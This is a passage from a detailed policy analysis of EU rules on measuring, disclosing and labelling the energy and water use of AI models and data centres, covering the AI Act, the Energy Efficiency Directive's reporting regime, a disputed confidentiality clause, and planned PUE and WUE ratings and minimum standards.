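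The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model, a study that follows a product from raw materials to disposal. According to the G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026), the analysis covered both training and inference, the latter for a response of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and left out the user's own device. Mistral reported greenhouse gases, water, and the depletion of scarce materials, which Google's paper does not report. It did not report electricity, so Mistral's response and Google's prompt can't be compared in kilowatt-hours, and their emissions figures are based on different units of work. Although both companies were unusually open, a customer still can't tell which model uses less energy.

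Most developers publish much less. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. It counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if the developer released the model itself or enough about its computing for outsiders to make an estimate. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, then fell sharply as AI became more commercial. By early 2025, most new models had neither kind of disclosure. Even that 10% includes models whose developers had only estimated their energy use from the rated power of their hardware.

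They also found that on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to many companies' models, 84% of the text processed in May 2025 went through models with no disclosure, 14% through models with indirect disclosure and 2% through models with direct disclosure. Only one of the platform's 20 most used models, from Meta, had direct disclosure. These figures cover one month on one platform and predate Google's paper, but there is no obvious reason to think that users of the big consumer chatbots were better informed at the time.

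Arcep (2025), the French telecoms regulator, told the Commission that 84% of the 754 models published no environmental information, but the 84% is a share of use in one month, not a share of models.

Luccioni and colleagues trace the origin of a much more famous figure, the claim that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. In 2023 the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, remarked that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. An analyst combined this with a figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search from a 2009 Google blog post. In April 2025 the researchers checked 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption and found that 53 repeated the result. In the example above, using 3 watt-hours instead of 0.3 would shorten the 38 days to less than four. Companies did not benefit from withholding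 their own figures here, since the estimate that spread instead was probably too high for an ordinary text query.

### The Commission's power to fix a method

The AI Act gives the Commission a way to end this confusion, at least in the documentation that developers keep for the authorities. Article 53(5), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*, lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate the entries in Annex XI, particularly those on computing resources and energy. The stated purpose is "comparable and verifiable documentation". A delegated act could, for example, require server-level metering with a separate PUE and define which experiments count as part of training, but it would not make the figures public.

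Commission officials said in November 2024 that they intended to use this power. Kroet reported in *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act* that Kilian Gross of the AI Office said the Commission could put a methodology in a delegated act once there was one. His colleague Irina Orssich recalled that during the negotiations on the AI Act it had been "hardly possible to measure" AI's energy consumption. This is hard to accept as a statement about engineering, because data centres had metered servers for years; the negotiators lacked agreement on what to count.

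In April 2026 the Commission opened a consultation to inform its study of measurement methods. Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU* describes an anonymous questionnaire for companies of all sizes that develop or use general-purpose models, and for their suppliers. Respondents had until 15 May to reply, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026).

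The Commission asked what kinds of data are available to companies. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) lists three main groups: computing resources, including the number of operations and the power drawn; electricity consumption, measured by software or physical meters; and details of the hardware, including its location and the data centre's overhead. The Commission also proposed to collect the assumptions behind each figure. With all of this information, an official could recalculate a developer's figure under a different boundary, so disagreements about the right boundary would do less damage. The questions covered both training and inference, although it is disputed whether Annex XI covers both.

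The AI Office promised an aggregated summary of the answers, Digital Watch reported when the consultation closed. Neither the summary nor a draft delegated act seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Developers have had to document their models' energy use since August 2025, so the first models covered by this duty have reached the market without a common method for measuring it.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. A Member of the European Parliament complained to her that the Code of Practice appears to excuse some developers from documenting energy use. The Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*) and asked the Commission to explain this position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman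 asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). She closed the inquiry in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act, but the complaint identified a real problem, because a method for measuring energy is of little use when a developer may leave the entry blank.

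### Several standards and no common one

The Commission would not have to invent a method from nothing. The G7 French Presidency lists several, all of them voluntary:

| Document | Body | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | The UN's telecoms agency and a European standards body | Method for training and inference over the full life cycle, including raw materials |
| IEEE P7100 | An international engineers' association | Energy, water, carbon, materials and waste, and computing efficiency |
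| AFNOR Spec 2314 | The French standards body | Methods for measuring and reducing AI's impact, and rules for verifiable claims |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Guidance, with an inventory of impacts and measurement methods |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | The international standards bodies | Overview of environmental aspects and possible metrics |

The last two are technical reports, which inform later standards but contain no requirements for a company to meet. The French document, often called the frugal AI specification, dates from June 2024 and is a preliminary step towards a standard. The "P" in IEEE P7100 is the IEEE's usual mark for a project still in development. None of the five is a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

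IEEE P7100 includes methods for separating AI from other computing in shared buildings, which is impossible with the EU's current data centre statistics. The joint ITU and ETSI method covers more of the embodied footprint because it tracks raw materials as well as energy. However, a life-cycle study needs data from chip manufacturers and their suppliers, and much of it will be estimates, whereas a developer can read its servers' electricity use from a meter. For Annex XI, which covers only energy and computing, the narrower measurement would be easier to check. Life-cycle methods make more sense for a later law on hardware, or for companies that want to report more than they must.

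Arcep has urged the Commission to use Article 40 of the AI Act to set a common method, possibly drawing on the French specification, and then to require the largest providers to publish their results. It welcomed the Commission's October 2025 announcement that it would soon ask the standards bodies for standards on reporting and documenting AI's effect on energy consumption. Such requests usually take years to produce standards. Waiting for them would be a mistake, because a delegated act would be faster and would bind every provider that has to document energy use.

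The choice of boundary also matters commercially. A company with very efficient buildings benefits from a facility-level figure, while one with efficient software benefits from a server-level figure, so it matters who sits on the standards committees. In November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the work of the organisations that develop harmonised AI standards more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request concerned AI standards in general, not energy in particular.

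### A label for AI models

The Commission's study is also meant to help design an energy and emissions label for AI models, which the Commission has been exploring. This label would be separate from the rating label for data centres.

The AI Energy Score, from Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University, is a voluntary forerunner to a possible EU label. It measures how much energy different models use for the same tasks on the same hardware. This makes the models comparable but does not show what a commercial service consumes, because a provider may use other chips, batch requests more efficiently or keep many machines idle. Google's figure reflects a commercial service's consumption but does not allow the same comparison between models. An EU label would have to favour one approach, and a standard test is probably the better basis for customers choosing between models,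 as it is for cars and refrigerators.

Energy labels are also harder to use for AI models than for refrigerators, because models that use less energy usually give worse answers. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, compare AI models with light bulbs. An old-fashioned bulb needs about 75 watts to produce 1,000 lumens and an LED about 11, so the buyer of an LED gives up nothing. A small language model uses less energy than a large one, but most users don't know how much worse its answers are. They would have to weigh the energy saving shown on the label against an uncertain loss of quality.

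Klesel and Messer ran an online experiment with 365 working adults in the United Kingdom, selected because they know the EU's appliance label. Each participant chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. The control group of 192 saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy label from A to G, on which the five-star model had an F and the three-star model a B. Both options were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

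Of those who saw the label, 39.3% chose the efficient option, compared with 4.7% of those who did not. The effect was stronger among people with greener attitudes, but those attitudes did not predict the choice when there was no label. The effect was much larger than is usual for such nudges, and it supports Le Goff's view that published figures can shift demand. Even so, about 60% of those who saw the label chose the model rated F.

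The experiment probably overstates the effect a label would have in practice. The participants received £1 for about ten minutes, and a poor answer mattered little to them, unlike somebody using AI to finish a contract or fix a program. The gap between B and F was also wide, and participants saw the label just as they chose a model. Klesel and Messer expect a smaller effect in real use. Many services now choose a model for the user automatically, so a label there could influence only the company that designs the system or the customer that buys it.

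People who picked the efficient option were less satisfied (a median score of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated the quality lower (5.00 against 5.33), although everyone had used the same model. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people perceived the answers as worse because they expected them to be. That is plausible, but the participants chose their own option, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Assigning the options at random would have tested the explanation better. If the effect is real, developers of efficient models have a reason to dislike a label that puts a low performance rating next to a good energy grade.

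The researchers also checked for a rebound effect, in which people who had made a green choice would then use the model more. They found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts, but they calculated that the test had very little chance of detecting such an effect. A good grade may therefore still encourage people to use AI more.

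## What data centres must report

Data centres fall under the Energy Efficiency Directive, while the AI Act deals with models. Since 2024, the directive has required operators of large data centres to report their electricity and water use every year. The resulting database is the EU's only systematic source of measured figures on the sector. The public can see little of it beyond totals and averages, and it doesn't separate AI from a data centre's other work.

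### Who reports, and when

Article 12 of the directive applies to data centres whose installed IT equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts of power. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. Annex VII lists the subjects that reports must cover, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which is in force, defines the corresponding measurements.

The threshold is based on the nominal power of servers, storage and network equipment, not their average power draw. It excludes many ordinary server rooms but hardly any serious AI installations, since five of Nvidia's recent AI racks, at around 120 kilowatts each, together exceed it.

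Operators must report on each of their data centres separately. The regulation distinguishes three types of data centre. An enterprise data centre serves only the company that runs it. In a colocation centre, customers install their own servers and rent space, power and cooling. In a co-hosting centre, the operator also provides the servers, as cloud companies generally do.

The first deadline was originally 15 May 2024, but the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal two days later and moved the deadline to 15 September 2024. Since 2025, operators have had to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. They use a national reporting system if their country has one, and otherwise enter the figures directly in the European database.

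The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) had asked for first-year reporting to cover only the indicators in Annex VII, measured under an existing European standard. The Commission kept its longer list but let operators leave out many figures in the first round, including total energy use, if they explained their technical reasons.

### What the reports contain

| Subject | What the operator reports |
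|---|---|
| The site | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type, start date, floor area, backup arrangements for power and cooling |
| Energy | Installed IT power, total consumption, consumption by IT equipment, consumption from backup generators |
| Water | Total input and the amount of drinking water in it |
| Heat and cooling | Heat reused outside the site, waste heat temperature, air temperature settings, refrigerants, local climate |
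| Renewable energy | Amounts from certificates, from purchase contracts and from the site itself |
| Electricity grid | Services to the grid and battery capacity offered to it |
| Computing | Server performance, storage capacity, data traffic in and out |

Operators measure total energy where it enters the site, and IT energy at the battery-backed units that protect the servers from power cuts. They must keep a record of their measuring points and devices for ten years, which should give an inspector something to check.

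The database then yields four ratios. Suppose a site uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year, 80 of them in its IT equipment. It takes in 40,000 cubic metres of water, passes 5 gigawatt-hours of heat to a district heating network and claims 90 gigawatt-hours of renewable energy. Then:

- PUE = 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25
- Water usage effectiveness (WUE) = 40,000 m³ ÷ 80,000 MWh = 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour
- Energy reuse factor = 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05
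- Renewable energy factor = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9

Irion complains that policymakers confuse sustainability with efficiency. That criticism applies less to this scheme than to most, because operators report the totals as well as the figures used to calculate the ratios.

### The first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, is the fullest account of the first round of reporting, which covered 2023. By June 2025, 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU had reported, or 35%, although the International Institute of Refrigeration gives 36%.

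Neither percentage is a true compliance rate. Only 608 of the 770 data centres reported an installed capacity above the 500-kilowatt threshold. The rest were smaller or did not give their capacity. The 2,199 is an estimate of all data centres, whatever their size, which the researchers based partly on a website where operators list themselves voluntarily. Compliance would be 28% if all 2,199 were above the threshold, and higher if many were too small to be covered. Nobody knows how much higher, because no national government could tell the researchers how many data centres it had.

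| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Without Germany, the EU figure would be 25%. Five countries supplied nothing, and Estonia supplied ranges that the researchers could not use. Ireland's low number, which the report attributes to difficulty in setting up a collection system, is especially unfortunate because data centres use so much of the country's electricity.

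Counting buildings may even flatter the result. The sites that gave a figure for total energy used an average of 19.8 gigawatt-hours, or about 15 terawatt-hours between them. The IEA's estimate for all EU data centres in 2024 is 70. The years differ and the IEA's total includes small sites, but the first round seems to have captured only about a fifth of the sector's electricity. Large sites were scarce. Just 55 reported more than 10 megawatts, and only one of those was in the Netherlands, where both Google and Microsoft run very large campuses. (Some 31 Dutch sites did not disclose their size.)

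This was partly because the scheme was new and its bulk upload function caused trouble. Colocation centres had a more lasting problem, because their customers own the servers and often the data about them, and contracts may forbid the operator to share those data.

### How good the figures are

The researchers judged that about 77% of the participating sites had reported consistent, plausible figures. Sites most often failed the check on full-load hours, which are roughly a site's yearly energy use divided by its installed power. A year has 8,760 hours, so no site can exceed that number, but some sites' reported figures gave a higher result, and others gave one below 50.

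Errors like these distort the averages. The mean installed capacity was 17 megawatts, but the median was 1.3 megawatts. Together with the mean IT consumption of 15.5 gigawatt-hours, the mean capacity would imply that the typical site used only as much electricity in a year as it would in about 900 hours at full load. Some operators probably entered watts where the form asked for kilowatts, and the report lists misread units as a likely cause of outliers.

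The published averages for the first round, weighted by energy use, were a PUE of 1.36 and a WUE of 0.58 litres per kilowatt-hour. (At least one account misprints the WUE unit as litres per megawatt-hour.) The PUE is credible, since dividing mean total energy by mean IT energy gives a similar figure, 1.28. But dividing mean water use by mean IT energy gives 1.37 litres per kilowatt-hour, more than double the published WUE. These means cover slightly different sets of sites and include some implausible entries, so they don't prove the published WUE wrong. Still, a result that depends so much on which sites the analysts exclude is a weak basis for policy.

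The International Institute of Refrigeration also gives a renewable energy factor of 0.87, most of which seems to come from purchased certificates. Only 8% of EU data centres recover heat, according to the Commission's second technical report (October 2025), cited in Jones Day's *Green Data Centers Pioneering Energy Efficiency and Sustainability in the EU* (2026).

Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, one of the two research institutes behind the first report, sees a significant gap between the policy's goals and the available data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. In its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE opposes minimum performance standards for now because several reporting rounds have yet to produce a robust baseline.

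It is unclear how far participation has risen since the first round. *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), by the data centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round, which covered 2024. The directive also required the Commission to assess the data for Parliament and the Council by 15 May 2025. InfoEUROPA's *Eficiencia energética de los centros de datos en la UE* (2026) gives the date of the official report, COM(2026) 500, as 21 September 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

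### The confidentiality clause

The Commission can see every site's figures, and each national government can see those for its own territory. The Commission's online dashboard shows everyone else totals for energy, water and installed power, the number of sites, and averages of the four ratios by country, type and size.

Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep all information about individual data centres confidential. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), a law firm's guide, describes this as a safeguard for potentially sensitive information. But the clause also classes all the information as commercially confidential under two laws that give the public access to official documents and to environmental information. A resident who asks how much water a nearby data centre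 uses will therefore be refused.

Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting site in the first round, so under this rule each country's total would be that site's own figure. The regulation requires at least three sites before the Commission may publish an average for a type or size category, but sets no such minimum for national totals. The technical report avoided the problem by withholding country figures based on fewer than three sites.

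On 17 April 2026 a group of news organisations reported the origin of the clause. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced it to Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In the Guardian, Niranjan, Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to keep datacentre emissions secret*, said the adopted wording was almost identical to what the companies had requested. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* also names Video Games Europe, whose members include Microsoft. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch printed the proposed and adopted texts side by side in *Copy, paste, govern* and called recital 12 and Article 5(5) "essentially plagiarized".

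The clause may be unlawful, which is a more serious objection than that Microsoft suggested it. Microsoft's suggestion doesn't make the clause wrong, since companies are entitled to comment on draft rules and the Commission had invited them to.

The legal argument is that Article 5(5) of the delegated act conflicts with the directive. Article 12 of the directive tells member states to make operators publish the information in Annex VII, except where EU or national law on trade secrets and confidentiality protects it. Publication is therefore the rule, and someone has to show that a particular item is secret. Article 5(5) reverses this by declaring every item confidential, including the data centre's name, which is often displayed at the site. A delegated act may fill in the details of a directive but may not contradict it.

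The second part concerns the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information. EU law implementing it covers information on energy use that affects the environment. To protect commercial interests, authorities may refuse a request for information, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest in each case. A blanket confidentiality rule prevents this case-by-case weighing. Authorities can't use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions into the environment. That stricter rule would probably cover exhaust from backup generators, but it less clearly covers electricity from the grid, since those emissions occur at power stations elsewhere.

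The Commission's best defence is that the same Article 12 says the European database should be public "on an aggregated level", so lawmakers evidently did not expect it to list every site. This justifies an aggregated dashboard, but it does not justify refusing every individual request or remove the operators' separate duty to publish. The clause binds the Commission and governments, not the operators, so a member state could comply with it and still require each operator to publish its own figures online.

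There are also practical reasons for secrecy. A competitor who knew a colocation site's installed power and actual consumption could estimate how full it was, and use that when bidding for its customers. This concern is stronger for colocation firms than for companies that fill their own buildings, and publishing the figures a year or two late would address much of it. The reports also describe the backup arrangements for power and cooling, which could help a saboteur. That is a good reason to withhold those entries, but a site's yearly water consumption would be of little use to an attacker.

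Secrecy also makes the errors harder to find, because outsiders can't spot an impossible figure for a single site if they see only a national average. According to the Uptime Institute, the Netherlands published its data earlier and more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent problems with data quality.

In a May 2026 letter, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful" and asked the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

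### What the September 2026 regulation changed

The September regulation, which does not apply yet, gives each data centre above the threshold a public rating label. The Commission plans to first review the scheme by the end of 2028, according to The Brussels Times. The March draft of the annexes (European Commission, 2026) put the data centre's name, operator and location on the label and graded its water usage effectiveness (WUE) from A to G. The accompanying draft regulation amended the 2024 rules to accommodate the scheme.

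Labels will give the public some information about individual sites for the first time under EU rules. But the grades are of limited use, because a large site and a small one can have the same water usage effectiveness (WUE), and a water company needs to know how many cubic metres each will take. The case for publishing the underlying totals is much the same as it was in April.

### The stricter German law

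Germany went further than EU rules require with its Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023, which lowered the reporting threshold to 300 kilowatts. The high German participation rate suggests that a national law with its own reporting system works better than a European form alone. However, Germany also has an organised industry and far more data centres than any other member state, which may have contributed to the high rate. Even with this system, Germany submitted its first-round data late.

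The act also sets minimum performance standards for data centres, which EU law does not yet do. As passed in 2023, it requires existing data centres to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Those that open from July 2026 must reach 1.2 within two years and reuse 10% of their energy, rising to 20% for those that open from July 2028. (The Commission's technical report gives 1.3 for new sites, a figure from the draft bill.) These standards are still ratios, so they do not limit how many efficient data centres a German operator may build.

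### Why no figure leads to a model

The European database does not record what a data centre's computers are used for. Suppose a colocation site serves an AI developer, a bank and a video service, and the operator reports consumption of 140 gigawatt-hours. The next year the bank leaves, the AI developer takes over its space, and the operator reports 140 gigawatt-hours again. AI's consumption at the site may have doubled, but no one could tell from the report.

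Two of the computing indicators, data traffic and server performance, are of limited help in measuring AI. Data traffic is a poor guide because AI can use a great deal of electricity to produce a few paragraphs of text, whereas a video service sends enormous files with little computation. For server performance, the regulation relies on a test called SERT. The European Commission's researchers warned that this indicator may be too vague and may not capture servers built around graphics processors, where AI computing is concentrated.

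The report also names the data centre's operator, not the company whose model runs there. A developer that rents all its computing from a cloud company reports nothing under the directive. A colocation operator may collect figures from its customers through an anonymous internal system, so its own records need not show which customer used what. A site's total describes one company's AI only where a developer fills the whole building with its own work. Even then, the figure combines all the developer's models and falls under the confidentiality clause.

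Officials can't easily fill the gap by combining this database with the AI Act's documentation. The energy department holds figures by building and year, while the AI Office can request figures by model, mostly for training, which may have taken place in several buildings or outside the EU. The two sets of figures have no common identifier.

Germany requires data centre operators to tell each customer how much energy is attributable to it. If the EU adopted this rule, an AI developer that rents data centre space could no longer say that the operator had not given it the figures, and the Commission could ask for totals by customer or by broad type of work. The developer would still have to divide its share among its models, since the data centre's meters cannot measure each model's energy use separately.

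## Efficiency labels and minimum standards for data centres

The EU plans to use the figures that operators report to publish grades for each large data centre from 2027, and it may later use them to set limits that every site has to meet. Both plans rely heavily on power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE), so their value depends on what these two ratios measure.

### What the ratios measure

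- PUE = total energy use of the data centre ÷ energy use of its IT equipment
- WUE = water use in cubic metres ÷ energy use of the IT equipment in megawatt-hours

Operators calculate power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water usage effectiveness (WUE) over a full year, because cooling takes more energy in summer. Lower values are better. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no energy overhead, and a site that uses no water has a WUE of zero.

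Suppose a site's IT equipment uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year and its PUE is 1.6, so the whole site uses 160 GWh. If the operator improves the cooling until the PUE is 1.2, the total falls to 120 GWh, a saving of 25%. If the operator then doubles the IT load, the site uses 240 GWh, 50% more than before the improvement, and its PUE is still 1.2.

The ratio can also get worse when consumption falls. A site with 100 GWh of IT use and 36 GWh of overhead has a PUE of 1.36. If the operator cuts IT use to 80 GWh by moving the same work onto fewer, busier servers, and overhead stays at 36 GWh, the total falls from 136 to 116 GWh but the PUE rises to 1.45. In practice overhead would fall somewhat, since there is less heat to remove, but the PUE gets worse unless overhead falls by at least a fifth.

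These limits matter because the Commission wants to triple data centre capacity. Its executive vice-president Teresa Ribera said that this must not triple the pressure on grids, water and energy bills (Mereu, 2026, *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*). Better ratios can help only a little. If IT use tripled along with capacity, and every site improved from the reported average PUE of 1.36 to 1.2, data centres would still use 2.6 times as much electricity as now. Even at a PUE of 1.0, which no real site can reach, they would use 2.2 times as much. Water use would double if the average WUE fell from 0.58 to 0.4. The average would have to fall to about 0.19 to keep water use constant.

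PUE is still a fair measure of what some operators control. A colocation company can make its building more efficient but not the servers, because its customers own them.

### The rating label

The European Commission adopted the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September as C(2026) 3472. It gives Parliament and the Council two months to object, a period that should have ended around 21 November unless one of them extended it. In early December it was still unclear whether the act had passed this stage, since neither institution seems to have announced an objection or an extension.

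The label is compulsory for every data centre that must report. Under the July draft, which Linklaters summarised in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), smaller sites and sites being designed or built may join voluntarily. The European database would generate each label automatically from the operator's yearly report. The draft set 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels, which would be public and valid for one year.

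Each data centre gets two grades from A to G, one for PUE and one for WUE. The March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), set the PUE limits shown below, and the July draft kept them. The adopted act also has one table of classes for energy and one for water.

| Class | PUE (drafts of March and July) | What falls in this class |
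|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | EU average for sites above 10 megawatts (1.21) |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | Suggested limit for the design of new sites (1.3) |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | EU average (1.36); suggested limit for existing sites (1.5) |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | World average for large sites in 2023 (1.58) |
| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | |
| G | above 1.9 | |

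In the drafts, data centres that use up to 0.10 litres of water per kilowatt-hour are in class A, and those that use more than 1.00 litres are in class G. The reported EU average of 0.58 litres falls between these classes.

The label also shows where the energy comes from, whether the operator has supported new clean power plants, how flexibly the site can respond to the grid's needs, and whether its waste heat is ready for reuse. These entries do not change the two grades. Operators can improve the entry on energy sources by buying green certificates, which is a weakness, but the certificates can't turn a poor PUE into an A. Mereu, who describes a single grade based on five measures rather than two separate grades, warns that a site running on coal or gas at night could earn a high grade by buying them.

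Small changes in definitions can move a site between classes. The July draft let operators subtract the energy they use to raise waste heat to a useful temperature, so a site that supplies a district heating network no longer gets a worse PUE for doing so. It also moved the measurement of IT energy closer to the servers, to the individual rack. This should make PUE values worse, although Linklaters expects it to improve them. Some electricity is lost on the way to the rack, and that loss no longer counts as IT energy. If the loss is 2%, a PUE of 1.30 becomes 1.33.

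For water, the adopted act replaces "potable water input" with "freshwater input". Linklaters points out that this includes river water and groundwater, so operators who had reported only drinking water may get a worse grade. The change is an improvement because rivers can also run short.

The label leaves out how efficiently the servers compute. The Uptime Institute, in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), expected operators to find the label broadly acceptable but criticised this omission. A data centre with ten-year-old servers can get an A if its cooling is good, even though new servers could do the same work with a fraction of the electricity. According to Linklaters, the July draft required the Commission to consider indicators of IT equipment performance, a single overall score, and audits of part of the data when it reviews the scheme by the end of 2028.

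The label may have most influence when it is used to make other decisions. Linklaters expects lenders to use it to decide what counts as green finance, and public bodies to use it to choose suppliers. The Commission also plans to use it in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Uptime Institute advises operators to consider publishing their own label a year early, so that they can deal with the consequences before the official one appears. If many do, some of the errors found in the first round of reporting should disappear.

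A site that does not report will presumably have no label. Mereu cites an anonymous Commission official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so this year. The 770 figure is doubtful, because it is the number of sites that reported in the first round, not the number required to report. But if participation has fallen, the first labels will cover only a small share of sites, and these will probably be more efficient than average.

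### The planned minimum standards

Minimum performance standards would stop a data centre rated G from carrying on as before, which a label alone does not do. The standards are at a much earlier stage than the label. They are still under consultation, and the Commission's proposal is due in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy. Mereu writes that the standards should become binding in that quarter, and *EU moves to curb energy and water for data centres* (Euronews, 2026) also puts their arrival in 2027. Both dates are too early, because Parliament and the Council would first have to agree on the law.

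Another problem with the timetable is that the study meant to support the standards will end some months after the proposal is due. The study began in late January 2026 and runs for about 24 months, according to the European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*. The Commission will therefore either base its proposal on interim results or publish it late.

The numbers now in circulation come from an earlier technical study, published in October 2025, and the Commission has not proposed them. As Mereu lists them, they are:

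- a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030
- a PUE below 1.3 for new data centres by design, and below 1.4 in actual operation within three years
- a WUE of at most 0.4 cubic metres per megawatt-hour by 2030
- renewable energy equal to 100% of consumption by 2030.

The looser limit for new sites in operation makes sense because data centres fill up gradually. Some of the overhead stays the same however full the halls are, so the PUE is high at first and falls as customers arrive.

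These PUE limits would affect small, old data centres much more than those that run AI. Large sites already average 1.21. A site that had to go from 1.9 to 1.5 would save 21% of its electricity, but a new AI data centre would probably meet the limit as already planned. Germany's own limits are already stricter, and Mereu reports that the Netherlands requires 1.2 for new sites. The suggested EU limits would therefore save little extra energy in two of the largest markets, although they could matter in countries without such rules.

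The water limit would be harder to meet. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites the Commission's 2026 report to Parliament and the Council, which found that most data centres exceed a WUE of 0.4. The technical study suggests that the average WUE may reflect the higher water needs of larger facilities. If so, the water limit would affect AI data centres more than the energy limit would.

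### Water against electricity

An operator can often lower one ratio by raising the other. Evaporative cooling removes heat by turning water into vapour and needs relatively little electricity. Other systems pass the heat to outside air through a heat exchanger. They use little or no water but need more electricity, particularly in hot weather.

Take a site with 100 GWh of IT use and two possible cooling systems, again with invented numbers.

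| | Evaporative | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.20 (class B) | 1.35 (class C) |
| WUE | 1.10 (class G) | 0.05 (class A) |
| Total electricity | 120 GWh | 135 GWh |
| Water | 110,000 m³ | 5,000 m³ |

Dry cooling saves 105,000 cubic metres of water but uses an extra 15 GWh of electricity. That electricity causes 750 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 9,000 tonnes on one that emits 600 grams. Dry cooling is clearly better in a dry region with clean power, but evaporative cooling may be better in a wet region that burns coal. The grades do not reflect the local water supply or grid, so they do not help with this choice. WUE also leaves out the water that power stations use to generate the extra 15 GWh.

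The trade association CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, objects that the label makes operators choose between their two grades. Its *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) argues that operators seeking a better water grade may turn to cooling that uses more energy and causes more emissions. The example above supports this. CCIA also complains that the scheme restricts evaporative cooling, but the label does not restrict any cooling method. The minimum standards might, since the evaporative site in the example would miss the suggested water limit by a wide margin. New designs may ease the conflict between the two grades. Onitiu and colleagues cite a Microsoft announcement from December 2024 of data centres that use no water for cooling.

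CCIA's other main objection is that a site in southern Spain has to meet the same criteria as one in Finland, where the outside air does much of the cooling. The adopted scheme includes a document that explains how weather affects PUE, but the document does not change the grade. The German internet industry association eco made the same complaint about an earlier draft. It wants operators to adjust the ratios for climate before the database assigns a class, because most customers will look only at the letter. Some countries, such as China, already set different PUE targets for warm and cool regions.

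The European Commission (2026) wants the label to make it easier to compare data centres in the same region, where the weather is similar. That does not fully answer CCIA's objection, since investors also choose between regions. But adjusting the grades for climate would hide real differences in energy use. A data centre in Seville uses more energy for cooling than an equally well-designed one in Helsinki, and the grid has to supply that energy whatever the reason. Climate adjustment makes more sense for the minimum PUE standards, which could otherwise keep well-run sites out of southern Europe. For water, a hot climate is an argument against adjustment, because the hottest places often have the least to spare.

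In *EU Data centre labels and why transparency is just the start*, Marasco (2026), a manager at the data centre company nLighten, calls for a "demand certificate" instead of a consumption certificate. The terms are similar to those in building law, where a demand certificate rates the energy a building should need under standard conditions and a consumption certificate rates the energy its occupants used. A demand certificate would help a well-built data centre that is still half empty. But because the rating would be based on a calculation, a site with badly run cooling could keep an A rating for years.

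### The efficiency paradox

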